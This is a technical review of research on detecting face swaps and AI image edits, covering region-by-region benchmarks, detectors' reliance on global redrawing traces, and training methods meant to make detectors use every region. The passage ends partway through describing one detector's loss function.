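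No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of the four schemes on face morphs. The evidence that region-naming pretraining raises the detection of one-region morphs to between 79% and 93% therefore comes from one group, one collection of about 1,900 faces and one set of morphing software. The closest recent equivalent, Reddy and Das's 2026 region-by-region benchmark, uses face swaps instead of morphs.

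## How well do current detectors find manipulation confined to one region?

Current detectors are worse at finding a face swap when it covers only one part of the face. In the benchmark by Reddy and Das, twelve published detectors have an average AUC of 0.82 for complete swaps, but 0.71 to 0.73 when the same swaps cover only the eyes, nose or mouth. Many detectors of AI edits in ordinary photographs respond mainly to a trace that the editing software leaves across the whole picture, and they miss most edits when that trace is absent.

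### How RLDF isolates a region

The benchmark, RLDF, starts from 1,000 pairs of videos in FaceForensics++, a widely used collection of genuine and manipulated face videos. Each of eight face-swapping programs replaced the whole face in 32 frames per pair. Another program outlined the chosen region in the original frame, and Reddy and Das kept the swapped face inside the outline and the original frame outside it. They used eight region settings (eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth, three combinations and the full face), which produced 2,048,000 forged images in total.

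The pixels outside the region come from the genuine frame, so a detector has to find evidence inside the region or at its edge. The outline is softened, but colour or sharpness can still change across it, and the outlining program sometimes makes mistakes. Reddy and Das warn that a detector could learn to recognise the compositing instead of the face swap. A tool that altered only the mouth might leave different traces.

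All twelve detectors were trained on FaceForensics++ and had seen no RLDF images.

### Checking the headline drop

The abstract reports an overall AUC drop of 10.5% under region-level evaluation. The results section gives 10.5% as the largest drop among detectors that score above 0.82 on older datasets, and the conclusion gives it as the largest drop when going from a full face to a single region.

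The main tables don't support the comparison with older datasets. The average AUC of the twelve detectors rises from about 0.71 on the five older datasets to 0.76 on the region test. Nine detectors improve, and the other three fall by 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02. The detector with the largest fall was close to guessing on both tests. FatFormer does score 10.5 points lower on the region test, but that drop is relative to a third test, the newer DF40 collection.

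None of these comparisons isolates the effect of region size. The older datasets contain different people, cameras and forgery programs, while the region test uses frames from the same video collection as the training images. The region test also includes full-face swaps, which raise its average.

The appendices allow a fairer comparison because they list each detector's AUC for each region and swap program. The table averages those values over the eight programs for five of the detectors and includes the mean of all twelve. The appendices have no separate results for eyebrows.

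| Detector | Full face | Eyes | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Effort | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ProDet | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DFD-FCG | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| UCF | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The detectors' mean score is about 0.10 lower when manipulation is confined to a single region than when it covers the full face, so the headline figure is roughly right for this comparison. Two of the twelve detectors perform near or below chance even on full faces, so their scores can't drop much further. Without them, the mean falls from 0.88 to 0.77.

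Results on full-face swaps are a poor guide to choosing a detector for partial swaps. SBI and Effort have the highest AUC on full-face swaps, but UCF beats both when only one region is swapped, whichever region it is. The confusion matrices show that the errors ProDet and Effort make on partial swaps are mostly fakes labelled as genuine, which is the more dangerous error at a border or in a newsroom.

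### Less evidence or an ignored region?

The mean AUC rises with the size of the swap, from 0.71 for the eyes to 0.77 for the eyes and nose, 0.80 with the mouth added and 0.82 for the full face. A smaller forgery contains less evidence, so we would expect even a detector that used every region equally well to be somewhat less accurate on it. The pattern therefore fits a shortage of evidence at least as well as a blind spot.

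The three single regions also have similar averages, but individual detectors vary more from region to region. On swaps made with the program FSGAN, the detector Xception has an AUC of 0.75 for the eyes and 0.91 for the mouth. FatFormer does better on the eyes (0.65) than on the mouth (0.56). In the 2018 morph experiment, the naive network did best on the eyes, but in RLDF the eyes are the hardest region on average. Detectors in general don't seem to neglect any particular region, so each detector needs its own test.

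Reddy and Das write that accuracy rises with region size for every swap program, but their results for a program called E4S are an exception. The mean AUC is 0.86 for the nose, 0.85 for the mouth and 0.84 for the full face. The detector UCF did better on the smaller forgery, scoring 0.92 on the mouth and 0.79 on the full face. The edge of the inserted region, or the contrast between swapped and genuine skin, may have supplied extra evidence.

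A useful control, which the benchmark lacks, would be to insert a genuine mouth from another frame of the same video, using the same softened outline. If detectors flagged those images too, they would be responding to the insertion. There is some indirect evidence that the edges are not an easy cue in general. SBI trains on artificially blended images and should be good at finding blended edges, yet its AUC falls from 0.94 on full faces to 0.74 on mouths.

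### A trace across the whole picture

RLDF leaves everything outside the region genuine, but many AI editing tools do not. Inpainting tools replace a marked area of a photograph with generated content. Most use a latent diffusion model, which compresses the photograph into a smaller code, generates new content in part of that code, and expands the result into a complete picture. The expansion redraws every pixel, including those outside the marked area.

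Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, argue that detectors rely largely on the resulting trace. Their explanation starts from how the compression is trained. If x is the original picture and z its code, the expansion that minimises squared error is the average of all pictures that share the code, E[x|z]. The variance of the originals splits into two parts:

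Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

The redrawn picture keeps only the first part. If the code contains little information about camera noise, that noise is almost entirely in the second part, so the redrawn picture has too little fine noise everywhere. Real models also use other training objectives, so the derivation doesn't guarantee this result for them, but the researchers measured the same kind of noise loss in several current models.

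The test set contains 30,000 sets of three images: a genuine photograph, a standard edit, and a strictly local edit. Both edits contain the same generated content, but outside that content the strictly local edit is identical to the genuine photograph. The photographs come from four collections of faces, street scenes, indoor scenes and everyday pictures, and three generators produced the edits. The median edit covers about 4% of the image, and about three quarters of the edits cover 20% or less. All images went through the same JPEG compression, so detectors couldn't use file format to identify the edited ones.

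Half of the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard edits | Accuracy, strictly local edits | Detection rate, standard | Detection rate, strictly local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
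| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |

Each commercial result is based on 1,000 images. DDA and B-Free are designed to avoid irrelevant differences between genuine and generated training images, yet DDA still lost almost 40 points. Of the 16 systems in the study, those that did best on standard edits generally dropped the most. False alarms stayed rare, so an operator who reviewed only the flagged images would see no sign of a problem.

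Some common editing programs make strictly local edits, leaving the surroundings unchanged. The researchers also tested the unmodified output of these programs, and the accuracy of Corvi2023 and B-Free was within three points of the figures in the table.

### Is the trace really the cause?

The detectors might have missed the strictly local edits for some other reason, such as an unnatural seam around the edit. Nebioglu and colleagues separated the possible causes by changing one element at a time and recording how often Corvi2023 labelled the result fake.

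| Image | Share labelled fake |
|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 1% |
| Genuine photograph, compressed and redrawn without any edit | 91% |
| Redrawn surroundings with genuine content in the marked area | 88% |
| Standard edit | 89% |
| Strictly local edit | 11% |
| Edit by a generator that never redraws the surroundings | 10% |

Redrawing an unedited photograph was enough to trigger the detector, and removing the generated content from a standard edit hardly changed the result. A seam probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on strictly local edits, since the generator in the last row preserves the surroundings on its own, and softening the edges of these edits in various ways didn't restore accuracy. General image damage doesn't explain the drop either, because Hive stayed at 88% or more and Sightengine at about 70% or more under blur, a spot of light and stronger compression.

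The second row also implies that a detector may call a genuine photograph fake if someone has run it through this kind of software, even without changing anything in it.

When Corvi2023 received only the edited area, it was about 75% accurate on both kinds of edit. It evidently has some ability to recognise generated content, but that ability contributes little to how it classifies the whole image.

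B-Free caught 95% of standard edits covering up to 5% of the image, but only 51% of strictly local edits of the same size. For edits covering more than 40% of the image, the rates were 100% and 99%. The 51% is well above chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance level. B-Free wrongly flags only about 2% of genuine photographs, so a detector that guessed at that rate would catch about 2% of the edits. Missing about half of the small, strictly local edits is a serious weakness, but B-Free is clearly responding to something in or around the edited area.

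People may also use the trace. In a test, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of standard edits but only 56.2% of strictly local ones. Most of the difference came from photographs of faces, where redrawing visibly alters features outside the edit.

### How far do the proposed remedies help?

The obvious remedy is to train detectors on strictly local edits. The researchers trained EfficientNet, a standard image network, on different mixtures of training images. They then tested it on standard edits, strictly local edits, and strictly local edits made with FLUX.1, a generator that wasn't used for the training images.

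| Share of strictly local edits among the training edits | Standard edits | Strictly local edits | Strictly local edits from FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Half | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| Three quarters | 86.6% | 69.4% | 58.6% |

Nebioglu and colleagues recommend the equal mixture, which gains 11 points on strictly local edits but loses six on standard ones. On the unfamiliar generator, it is still not much better than guessing. Another of their four networks, based on the image model CLIP, achieved the best result, 75.3%, when trained only on strictly local edits.

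Retraining B-Free on strictly local edits raised its accuracy on them from 81.1% to 84.7% and its result on small edits from 56% to 65%. Retraining it on standard edits instead lowered its accuracy on strictly local edits to 62.8%. A developer who trains a detector on more AI edits without checking whether the editing software also changed the rest of the image could therefore make it worse at finding the edits themselves.

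The researchers attribute the problem to the networks' design rather than the amount of data. Ten times as much data added only about 7.5 points. A network trained on crops of the edited areas classified such crops with 88.7% accuracy, so the generated content is recognisable without its surroundings. These results suggest that a different design could help, but they don't show that it would close the gap.

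### Two failures that can look the same

A detector may ignore the manipulated region, or it may base its verdict on evidence outside that region. Both kinds miss a small edit in an otherwise untouched photograph, but they differ on other images. For example, one detector might rely entirely on the eyes and another entirely on the trace of redrawing.

| Photograph | Detector relying on the eyes | Detector relying on the trace |
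|---|---|---|
| Mouth edited, the rest untouched | Misses the edit | Misses the edit |
| Mouth edited, whole picture redrawn | Misses the edit | Raises an alarm |
| Eyes edited, the rest untouched | Raises an alarm | Misses the edit |
| Genuine photograph, redrawn | No alarm | False alarm |

The first detector's result depends on where the edit is, while the second's depends on which software made the edit and how that software treated the rest of the picture. Real detectors can have both weaknesses to some degree.

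The second detector catches edits to the eyes, nose and mouth when they redraw the whole picture, as standard edits do, but it does not catch strictly local edits. A region-by-region test that used only standard edits would therefore be badly misleading, because the detector would appear to cover every region.

Training on forgeries in many different regions should help the first detector, but it won't help the second if every training forgery carries the trace, as with the software trace in the two-region example.

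RLDF and the 2018 partial morphs avoid this problem by keeping genuine pixels outside the forged region. Their results therefore better show how well detectors use the regions themselves, apart from possible traces at the edges.

### Other tests of local edits

Before the inpainting-exchange study, *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) had already separated the two kinds of edit in a dataset of about 75,000 inpainted images. Traditional methods for locating forgeries found edits inserted into an otherwise original picture, but failed when the generator had redrawn the whole picture. Detectors of generated images could flag the redrawn pictures but couldn't show where the edit was. *TGIF2* (2026) names only one other dataset, SAGI, that makes the same distinction. For most other collections of AI edits, we therefore can't tell from a high score which evidence the detector used.

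Edit size matters in most of these tests. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) found that detectors trained on many generators did well when the edit covered more than half of the image and poorly when it covered less than a fifth. Its conclusion lists fully redrawn images among both the easy and the difficult cases, so it doesn't help separate the two failures. In one part of *DailyBench* (2026), the edit is a rectangle covering 30% of the image. The benchmark also includes the removal and replacement of single objects. B-Free caught 90% of strictly local edits covering 20 to 40% of the image, so a detector could do well on *DailyBench*'s rectangles and still miss a small object.

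*FakeParts* (2025) tests detectors on partly manipulated videos. Three detectors, AIGVDet, NPR and DeMamba, caught 30 to 56% of completely generated videos, but fewer than 22% of face swaps and only 6 to 7% of videos in which a generator had filled in an area or extended the picture beyond its original border. Three other detectors, based on CLIP, did better on partial manipulations than on complete ones. However, a high detection rate means little if the detector also flags many genuine videos.

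*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) addresses that concern by pairing edited photographs found online with their originals. A detector has to flag the edited photograph and accept the original, which exposes detectors that flag almost everything. But a detector that relies on the trace of redrawing could still pass if the edited photograph carries the trace and the original doesn't. Catching it would require pairs with strictly local edits or redrawn originals.

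*Face2Parts* (Uddin, Tasnim and Oh, 2026) includes a small test of manipulation confined to one facial part, using lip-synchronised videos of two US presidents in which the mouth was changed to match other speech. It compared a detector that used features of the whole face with one that also used the complete frame and separate crops of the eyes, nose and lips. With three versions of the underlying image model, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.87, from 0.83 to 0.91 and from 0.90 to 0.92. The collection contains only 16 genuine and 16 forged samples, 12 of them reserved for testing, so a few unusual videos could account for much of the difference. The additional features also helped on most collections of complete face swaps, so the gain may come partly from having more information of any kind.

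## Can changes to the training images make a detector use more regions?

Training on partial morphs requires software that can forge one region at a time. Two other approaches start from ordinary training images. One hides parts of each image, ideally those the detector relies on most, and the other adds traces of generation to randomly chosen patches of genuine photographs. Both have raised accuracy, and hiding regions has made a face-swap detector less dependent on the eyes. However, the developers of the two main methods described here did not test them on forgeries confined to a single region.

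### Hiding random parts of the image

Random erasing covers a rectangle at a random position in each training image, usually with noise. When the rectangle hides the eyes, the detector can only label the image correctly by using something else, such as the mouth. The loss on that image stays high until it does, so the detector keeps receiving a strong training signal to use the mouth.

Some developers of detectors for generated images hide large parts of the training images. *Learning on Less* (2024) blocks out a random area of each training image, and *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) tests how much to hide. On GenImage, a collection of pictures from eight generators, mean accuracy rose from 91.6% with up to 20% of each training image hidden to 96.2% with up to 40% hidden. The best range was 60 to 80%. On another collection, whose training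 images were smaller and of poorer quality, hiding less worked better.

A wholly generated picture can still be useful for training when most of it is hidden, because every remaining patch came from the generator. A face swap has traces in fewer places, so hiding most of the picture could easily remove all of them.

### Aiming at the regions the detector relies on

Wang and Deng (2021), in *Representative Forgery Mining for Fake Face Detection*, pointed out that a single random rectangle used to hide part of a training image may miss the regions a detector relies on and cannot cover two that are far apart. Their method finds those regions and hides them.

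The network gives each image two scores, O_fake and O_real. For every pixel, the method calculates how much a small change in its value would shift the two scores relative to each other:

Map = max |∇O_fake − ∇O_real|

Here ∇ is the gradient, the change in a score per unit of change in the pixel, and the maximum is over the three colour channels. If a small change in one channel raises the fake score by 0.03 and lowers the real score by 0.02, the pixel's sensitivity for that channel is 0.05 divided by the size of the change.

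The method then ranks the pixels by sensitivity and covers the top one with a rectangular block of random pixel values, placed at a random offset around it. It repeats this with the next pixel in the ranking that is still visible, and stops after three blocks. In the main experiments, each block could cover up to 120 by 120 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 29% of it. The method covers genuine and fake images in the same way, and the network trains on the covered versions.

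The map is recalculated at every training step, so if the detector switches from the eyes to the nose, the blocks start to cover the nose. Each training step therefore takes two forward and two backward passes instead of one of each. Wang and Deng also tried recalculating the map after each block, which tripled the processing time and brought no clear improvement.

### How much did the aiming add?

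The researchers trained Xception, a standard image network, on DFFD, a collection of about 59,000 genuine and 240,000 fake faces. The network's AUC was already 0.9994 without erasing, so they compared detection rates at very strict thresholds.

| Erasing during training | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | Detection rate at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 87.2% |
| One random block | 97.2% | 92.6% |
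| Several random blocks | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| One block on the most sensitive region | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Several blocks on the most sensitive regions | 98.4% | 95.5% |

At the stricter threshold, erasing one random block produced about two thirds of the total gain, and aiming the blocks added roughly two points. Aiming mattered more on Celeb-DF, a harder collection of face-swap videos. At 0.1% false alarms, random erasing lowered the detection rate from 89.1% to 88.1%, while aimed erasing raised it to 93.9%.

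These figures do not show whether the detector used more of the face. A better test replaced one part of each fake face with pixels from a random real face and left the rest fake. The results below are for Celeb-DF.

| Part made genuine | AUC, no erasing | AUC, aimed erasing | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms, no erasing | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms, aimed erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
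| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| Eyes | 0.700 | 0.934 | 0.8% | 20.5% |
| Nose | 0.828 | 0.989 | 2.9% | 48.3% |
| Mouth | 0.983 | 0.985 | 46.2% | 46.3% |
| Remaining skin | 0.853 | 0.979 | 8.2% | 45.4% |

Trained without erasing, the detector did little better than chance when the eyes were genuine, even though the nose, mouth and skin were still fake. Aimed erasing removed much of its dependence on the eyes, but at the strict threshold the detector still missed about four in five of the faces with genuine eyes. The genuine eyes came from another person, so part of the drop in performance may reflect the unfamiliar mixture.

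### Why surviving the loss of one region is not region coverage

In this test, three of the four parts are always fake. A detector that used only the eyes and nose could pass every row, because at least one of them is fake each time. It would still miss a face in which only the mouth was forged.

The two-region detector from the discussion of training shows a further difficulty. Suppose erasing sets a hidden cue to 0, halfway between genuine and forged. The training set contains three versions each of a genuine photograph and a complete forgery, one whole, one with the eyes hidden and one with the mouth hidden. When the eyes are hidden, only the mouth cue of 0.25 is left, so the mouth weight has to rise to 4. The widest-margin classifier for these six images has weights (1, 4), the same weights as training on partial forgeries gives, but its bias is 0 instead of 1.

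| Photograph | Score after erasing (bias 0) | Score after training on partial forgeries (bias 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | −2 | −1 |
| Only the mouth forged | 0 | 1 |
| Only the eyes forged | 0 | 1 |
| Both forged | 2 | 3 |

After training with erased regions, the detector responds to the mouth, but the genuine eyes cancel out the forged mouth, so the score exactly equals the threshold. Erasing never produces training images with a forged region next to a genuine one, so the network can't learn from it that one forged region is enough for an alarm. In this example, lowering the threshold to −1 separates all the forgeries from the genuine photograph, but a developer would need some partial forgeries to find that threshold. A real network may combine regions in a way that is harder to correct.

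### How guided erasing can fail

The detector can learn to use the blocks as a cue, because their positions depend on its sensitivity map, which may differ between genuine and fake faces. If the blocks usually covered the eyes of fake faces and the cheeks of genuine ones, the detector could learn to label training images with covered eyes as "attack" without using any facial features. This cue would be absent in use, because those photographs have no blocks.

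An older method, adversarial erasing, cuts the highlighted area of a heatmap out of training images. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it lowered the detection rate on Celeb-DF from 89.1% to 84.1%. Wang and Deng think this was probably because the network could learn the outline and position of the finely shaped masks, and because the heatmap, computed from the network's last convolutional layer, located the forged areas poorly.

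They write that their own blocks never leak such information. Random offsets and random pixel values make leakage less likely, but the positions still come from the detector, so leakage is still possible. One could test for it by training a second network to predict the labels from the block positions alone.

Erasing blocks can also hide every trace of a forgery while the image keeps its attack label, which teaches the network to classify genuine skin as an attack. This would happen often with partial forgeries, since a single block can easily cover a forged mouth.

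Block size also affects detection, and the best size depends on the training data. The researchers built two small training sets from Celeb-DF, one limited to eight source faces and the other to eight target identities. When every training image contained blocks, blocks of up to 30 pixels raised the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms from 40.2% to 47.2% with the first set, but blocks of up to 120 pixels lowered it to 35.0%. With the second set, the larger blocks worked better, raising the rate from 41.9% to 50.2%. The advice is to start with small blocks and increase their size until performance peaks. Finding that peak requires test images similar to the forgeries the detector will be used on.

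### Few-patch bias in detectors of generated images

Yang and colleagues found a similar dependence in detectors of wholly generated images and called it few-patch bias. Covering a single patch reduced accuracy by 18.7% on average, and the drop varied with the patch's position. Yet when they filled the whole picture with copies of one randomly selected patch, detectors still correctly classified 90% of the images in the part of GenImage made with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

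The second result shows that a single patch usually contains enough evidence for detection. *Look Closer* (2026) supports this with a detector trained and tested on one square from each image. Accuracy was 98.8% with a random square covering a sixteenth of the image and 99.0% with the whole image.

To measure how much each patch contributes, Yang and colleagues define its effect as the score with the patch minus the score without it:

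effect(i, j) = δ(I) − δ(I without patch i, j), where δ = score for "synthetic" − score for "real"

If covering one patch reduces an image's δ from 4 to 1, that patch has an effect of 3. In naively trained detectors, a few patches had large effects and most had small ones.

The researchers removed a patch by setting its pixel values to zero. This leaves an empty square, which probably never appeared in the detector's training images. Some of the measured effect, and some of the 18.7% drop, may therefore come from the square rather than the missing evidence. Replacing a generated patch with a matching genuine one would avoid this problem.

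A small effect from covering a patch doesn't prove that the detector ignores it, either. Suppose a detector gives the same high score whenever at least one of two patches shows a trace. If both show one, covering a single patch doesn't change the score, so each patch has an effect of zero even though the detector uses both.

### Panoptic Patch Learning

The proposed remedy, Panoptic Patch Learning, adds new training images and a second loss.

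To make a training image, the method passes a genuine photograph through Stable Diffusion 1.4 at low strength. The reconstruction looks almost the same but carries the generator's traces. The method divides each version into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then builds a mixed image by taking a random half of the patches from the reconstruction and the rest from the original. The mixed image is labeled as an attack. During training, each fake image has a 90% chance of being replaced by one of these mixtures. The traces lie in different places each time, so the detector cannot rely on a fixed set of positions.

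The second loss uses the fact that the developer knows which patches are reconstructed. The network turns every patch into a list of numbers, its embedding. For two patches whose embeddings are a distance d apart, the loss is

- d² if both are genuine or both are reconstructed,
- max(0, 1 − d²) if one is genuine and the other reconstructed.

Two reconstructed patches with a squared distance d² of 0.4 add 0.4 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A genuine and a reconstructed patch at the same distance add 0.6, so training pushes them apart until d² reaches 1. This contrastive loss makes up 30% of the total, and the ordinary classification loss makes up the other 70%. Adding the contrastive loss lengthened one pass through the training data from three hours to four.

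The patch labels resemble the region labels in region-naming pretraining. But the verdict comes from a separate embedding of the whole image, and the contrastive loss doesn't act on that embedding directly. The network could learn to tell the patches apart without giving them equal influence on the verdict.

The version based on the image model CLIP, trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, reached a mean accuracy of 97.2% over GenImage's eight generators. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 95.8%. The lead was much larger on DRCT-2M, a collection of images from variants of Stable Diffusion, where the scores were 99.5% and 91.4%.

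Results on Chameleon, a collection of pictures from online sources, were far weaker. Even after training on all of GenImage, the CLIP version detected only 39% of the fakes and correctly classified 92% of the genuine pictures. A version based on another image model, DINOv2, detected 50% of the fakes and correctly classified 89% of the genuine pictures.

### Does more even use of patches improve generalisation?

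Yang and colleagues argue that detectors generalise better to unfamiliar generators when their patch effects are more even. Part of their evidence is a comparison of existing detectors, in which DRCT has more patches with large effects than UnivFD and, they say, performs substantially better. But in their own results on GenImage, DRCT scores 89.4% and UnivFD 88.8%. The gap is wide only on DRCT-2M, which comes from DRCT's developers. DRCT also adds a contrastive loss on difficult examples, which could improve both evenness and accuracy without one causing the other.

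The ablations come closer to a causal test because they change one part of the training at a time. In the most useful one, the reconstructed half of the image was either chosen at random or always in the same place.

| Position of the reconstructed half | Mean accuracy on GenImage |
|---|---|
| Random patches of 14 by 14 pixels | 97.2% |
| Random quarters of the picture | 96.6% |
| Always the upper half | 95.0% |
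| Always the lower half | 94.4% |
| Always the left half | 94.3% |
| Always the right half | 90.0% |

Every row has the same kind of trace covering the same share of the picture, so the differences suggest that varying the trace's position helps. Scattering the traces finely seems to matter much less, since two random quarters did nearly as well as 128 small patches.

Another ablation removed random patches instead of reconstructing them. Accuracy was 88.5% with 10% of the patches removed, 94.2% with 15% removed and 89.1% with 20% removed. There is no obvious reason for accuracy to peak at 15%, so results may vary by several points between training runs. That would make most of the differences in the table uncertain. Yang and colleagues suggest that reconstruction worked better than removal because it keeps the picture complete and so makes the task harder. The empty squares may also have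 been a distraction.

These results do not establish that evenness causes the improvement in generalisation. Heatmaps and a distribution plot show more even effects for the full method, but the researchers give no such measurements for the fixed-position versions.

Another weakness of the plot is that it depends on the scale of the detector's scores. It rescales each patch's effect to e^(effect − largest effect), so the most influential patch always gets 1. If two patches have effects of 3 and 1, the weaker one gets 0.14. If another detector's scores were all ten times smaller, the effects would be 0.3 and 0.1, and the weaker patch would get 0.82. The second detector would appear to use the patches far more evenly, even though they contribute in the same proportions.

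An experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues independently supports the narrower claim that it matters where the traces appear in training images. They trained one EfficientNet on standard edits and another on strictly local ones. On GenImage's wholly generated pictures, the network trained on local edits had an AUC 0.039 higher on average over five runs. Its AUC was still only 0.70 to 0.76, and the experiment did not measure how evenly either network used the patches.

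### When only a few patches contain evidence

Panoptic Patch Learning is based on the premise that every patch of a fake image carries traces of generation. Yang and colleagues limit their work to fully generated images, where this is true. In a local edit, most patches are genuine, and using all of them equally could hide the forgery.

Suppose a detector scores each of 256 patches, giving 1 to a generated patch and −1 to a genuine one, and averages the results. A fully generated picture scores 1 and a genuine photograph scores −1. The median edit in Nebioglu and colleagues' test set covered about 4% of the picture, or roughly ten patches. A photograph with an edit that size would score −0.92, and ordinary variation between photographs could easily hide the difference of 0.08.

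A detector that uses every patch could average them, or it could raise an alarm if any one looked generated. Only the second kind has region coverage, but patch effects measured on wholly generated pictures don't distinguish the two well.

The closest test of dilution comes from Reddy and Das, whose detector combines an average over all patches with a second summary that gives more weight to suspicious ones. When they removed the second summary, accuracy on their partial-swap benchmark fell from 76.1% to 60.5%, while accuracy on older collections of complete manipulations stayed the same. These accuracy results match what dilution would produce, but the AUC on partial swaps barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.850, so the detector still ranked fakes above genuine images almost as well as before. The main problem was that its threshold no longer fitted the scores, as in the two-region example after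 erasing.

Averaging may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Removing the average and keeping only the weighted summary lowered accuracy almost as much, to 61.7%, with the same AUC of 0.850. The experiment is better evidence for combining the two summaries than for any claim about dilution.

No published work seems to test Panoptic Patch Learning on local edits. The most similar method that has been tested on them is B-Free, which also trains on reconstructions of genuine photographs. It caught only about half of the smallest strictly local edits. Panoptic Patch Learning might do better, because its training images place genuine and reconstructed patches side by side. But half of each mixed image is reconstructed, while a typical edit covers less than 5% of the image. Yang and colleagues chose that proportion because it worked best on wholly generated pictures. A detector of small edits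 would probably need to train on images with a much smaller reconstructed share.

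## Can a detector be built to judge each region separately?

A developer can change the network rather than the training images, so that it has to judge each region from that region alone. For example, a detector that receives only the mouth cannot rely on the eyes. Several published designs do this at least in part. Combining the answers into one verdict is then difficult, because every extra answer is another chance of a false alarm.

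### One classifier for each part of the face

In *Finding Facial Forgery Artifacts with Parts-Based Detectors*, Schwarcz and Chellappa (2021) trained separate networks for the nose, the mouth, the eyes, and the chin with the jawline. Each network produces a coarse map of the image and bases its verdict only on the average of that map. Training combines the ordinary loss on the verdict with a loss on the map, which has ten times the weight. The target map is 1 inside the network's own region and 0 elsewhere for a fake face, and 0 everywhere for a genuine one.

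These losses alone wouldn't stop a mouth network from recognising the fake from the eyes and then filling in the mouth on its map. To prevent this, the researchers cut off the Xception network after its second block, so that each point on the map depends only on a small area of the image around it.

The table gives the AUC of networks trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on that collection and two others.

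| Test collection | Whole face, full Xception | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Chin and jawline | All four parts, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.644 | 0.633 |
| DFDC | 0.673 | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.627 |

A network that sees only the mouth reaches an AUC of 0.914, so if a whole-face detector ignores mouths in this collection, a lack of evidence there isn't the reason. The eye network did worst, even though the forgery programs changed the pixels around the eyes most. The amount of visible change is evidently a poor guide to how well a region reveals a forgery.

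A mouth network of this kind should respond to a forged mouth beside genuine eyes, because it receives almost no information about the eyes. Schwarcz and Chellappa did not test this.

### Masks that mark the forged area

Two years earlier, in *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2019; presented at a computer vision conference in 2020) had trained a single network using masks that marked the forged parts of a face. The network estimates a map of the forged area and multiplies its internal features by that map, so features from areas mapped as genuine have little effect on the verdict. If the map gives a forged mouth a value near zero, the later layers receive almost nothing from the mouth.

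When the original photograph was available, the researchers subtracted it from the forged one and made a mask of every pixel that differed by more than a tenth of the brightness range. During training, they penalised the map wherever it differed from this mask.

For forgeries without an original, they used a weaker loss, which depends only on how close the highest value anywhere on the map is to 0.75. Suppose the eyes and the mouth are both forged, and the map shows 0.75 at the eyes and 0 at the mouth. The weaker loss is zero, so it does nothing to correct the missed mouth. With a full mask, the 0 at the mouth would still be an error, much as it would be in region-naming pretraining.

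### A loss for every patch

In *Look Closer* (September 2026), one network classifies up to 64 small crops of each image. Each crop has its own loss during training, and the detector averages the crops' probabilities only when in use. The paper calls this patch-wise supervision.

The usual alternative is to average the crops' scores first and apply one loss to the result. Suppose a generated image has two crops, one with a margin of 6 and one misclassified with a margin of −1. The average margin is 2.5, so with the logistic loss the learning signal is about 0.08 for both crops. With separate losses, the misclassified crop has a signal of 0.73. *Look Closer* uses a variant of this loss that further reduces the signal from well-classified images.

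On GenImage, separate losses gave mean accuracies of 95.4%, 95.2% and 93.6% with three networks, while a single loss on the average gave 72.4%, 80.2% and 77.7%. The paper reports that the 95.4% comes from a model chosen by its test results, and that the record of how the other models were chosen is incomplete. In the one case where it could compare, choosing a model on the test images added 3.3 points, so selection alone probably doesn't explain differences of 15 to 23 points.

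Some patches are more informative than others, however. In the paper's single-patch test on generated faces, accuracy with a random patch was about 99%, almost as high as with the whole image. Accuracy was about the same with the least visually complex patch, but fell to 97.93% with a patch of medium complexity and 94.91% with the most complex one. A detector that judges patches separately might therefore still be less accurate in highly textured areas.

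Patch-wise supervision gives every crop the label of its image, which is correct only if the whole image is generated. If an edit covers 4% of a photograph, about 246 of 256 patches are genuine but would be labeled "attack". The paper leaves partial edits outside its scope. Masks like those of Dang and colleagues could provide correct labels, as the patch labels in Panoptic Patch Learning do for its mixed images.

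### A network guided by its own mask

Reddy and Das proposed a detector for their region-by-region benchmark. It divides the face into 256 patches, and a partly retrained CLIP model turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network called MaskNet then gives each patch a forgery score between 0 and 1, using only that patch's list. The researchers chose to score each patch separately because sharing information between patches can produce a useless mask of all zeros or all ones.

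The scores then influence an attention step, which takes a weighted average of the patches. The weight of patch i is proportional to

exp(relevance_i + log(score_i + 0.000001)) = (score_i + 0.000001) × exp(relevance_i)

Relevance is a learned measure of how well the patch matches the features the network is trained to detect. If two patches are equally relevant and score 0.9 and 0.01, the first gets 90 times the weight. The final classifier receives this weighted average and a plain average of all patches, and outputs one verdict.

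The weights always add up to one, so only the ratios between scores matter. If every patch scores 0.01, the weights are practically the same as if every patch scored 0.9. A uniform mask therefore has almost no effect, which is why the training has to prevent one. The total loss is

L = L_cls + 0.1 L_ent + 0.5 L_real + 0.3 L_fake

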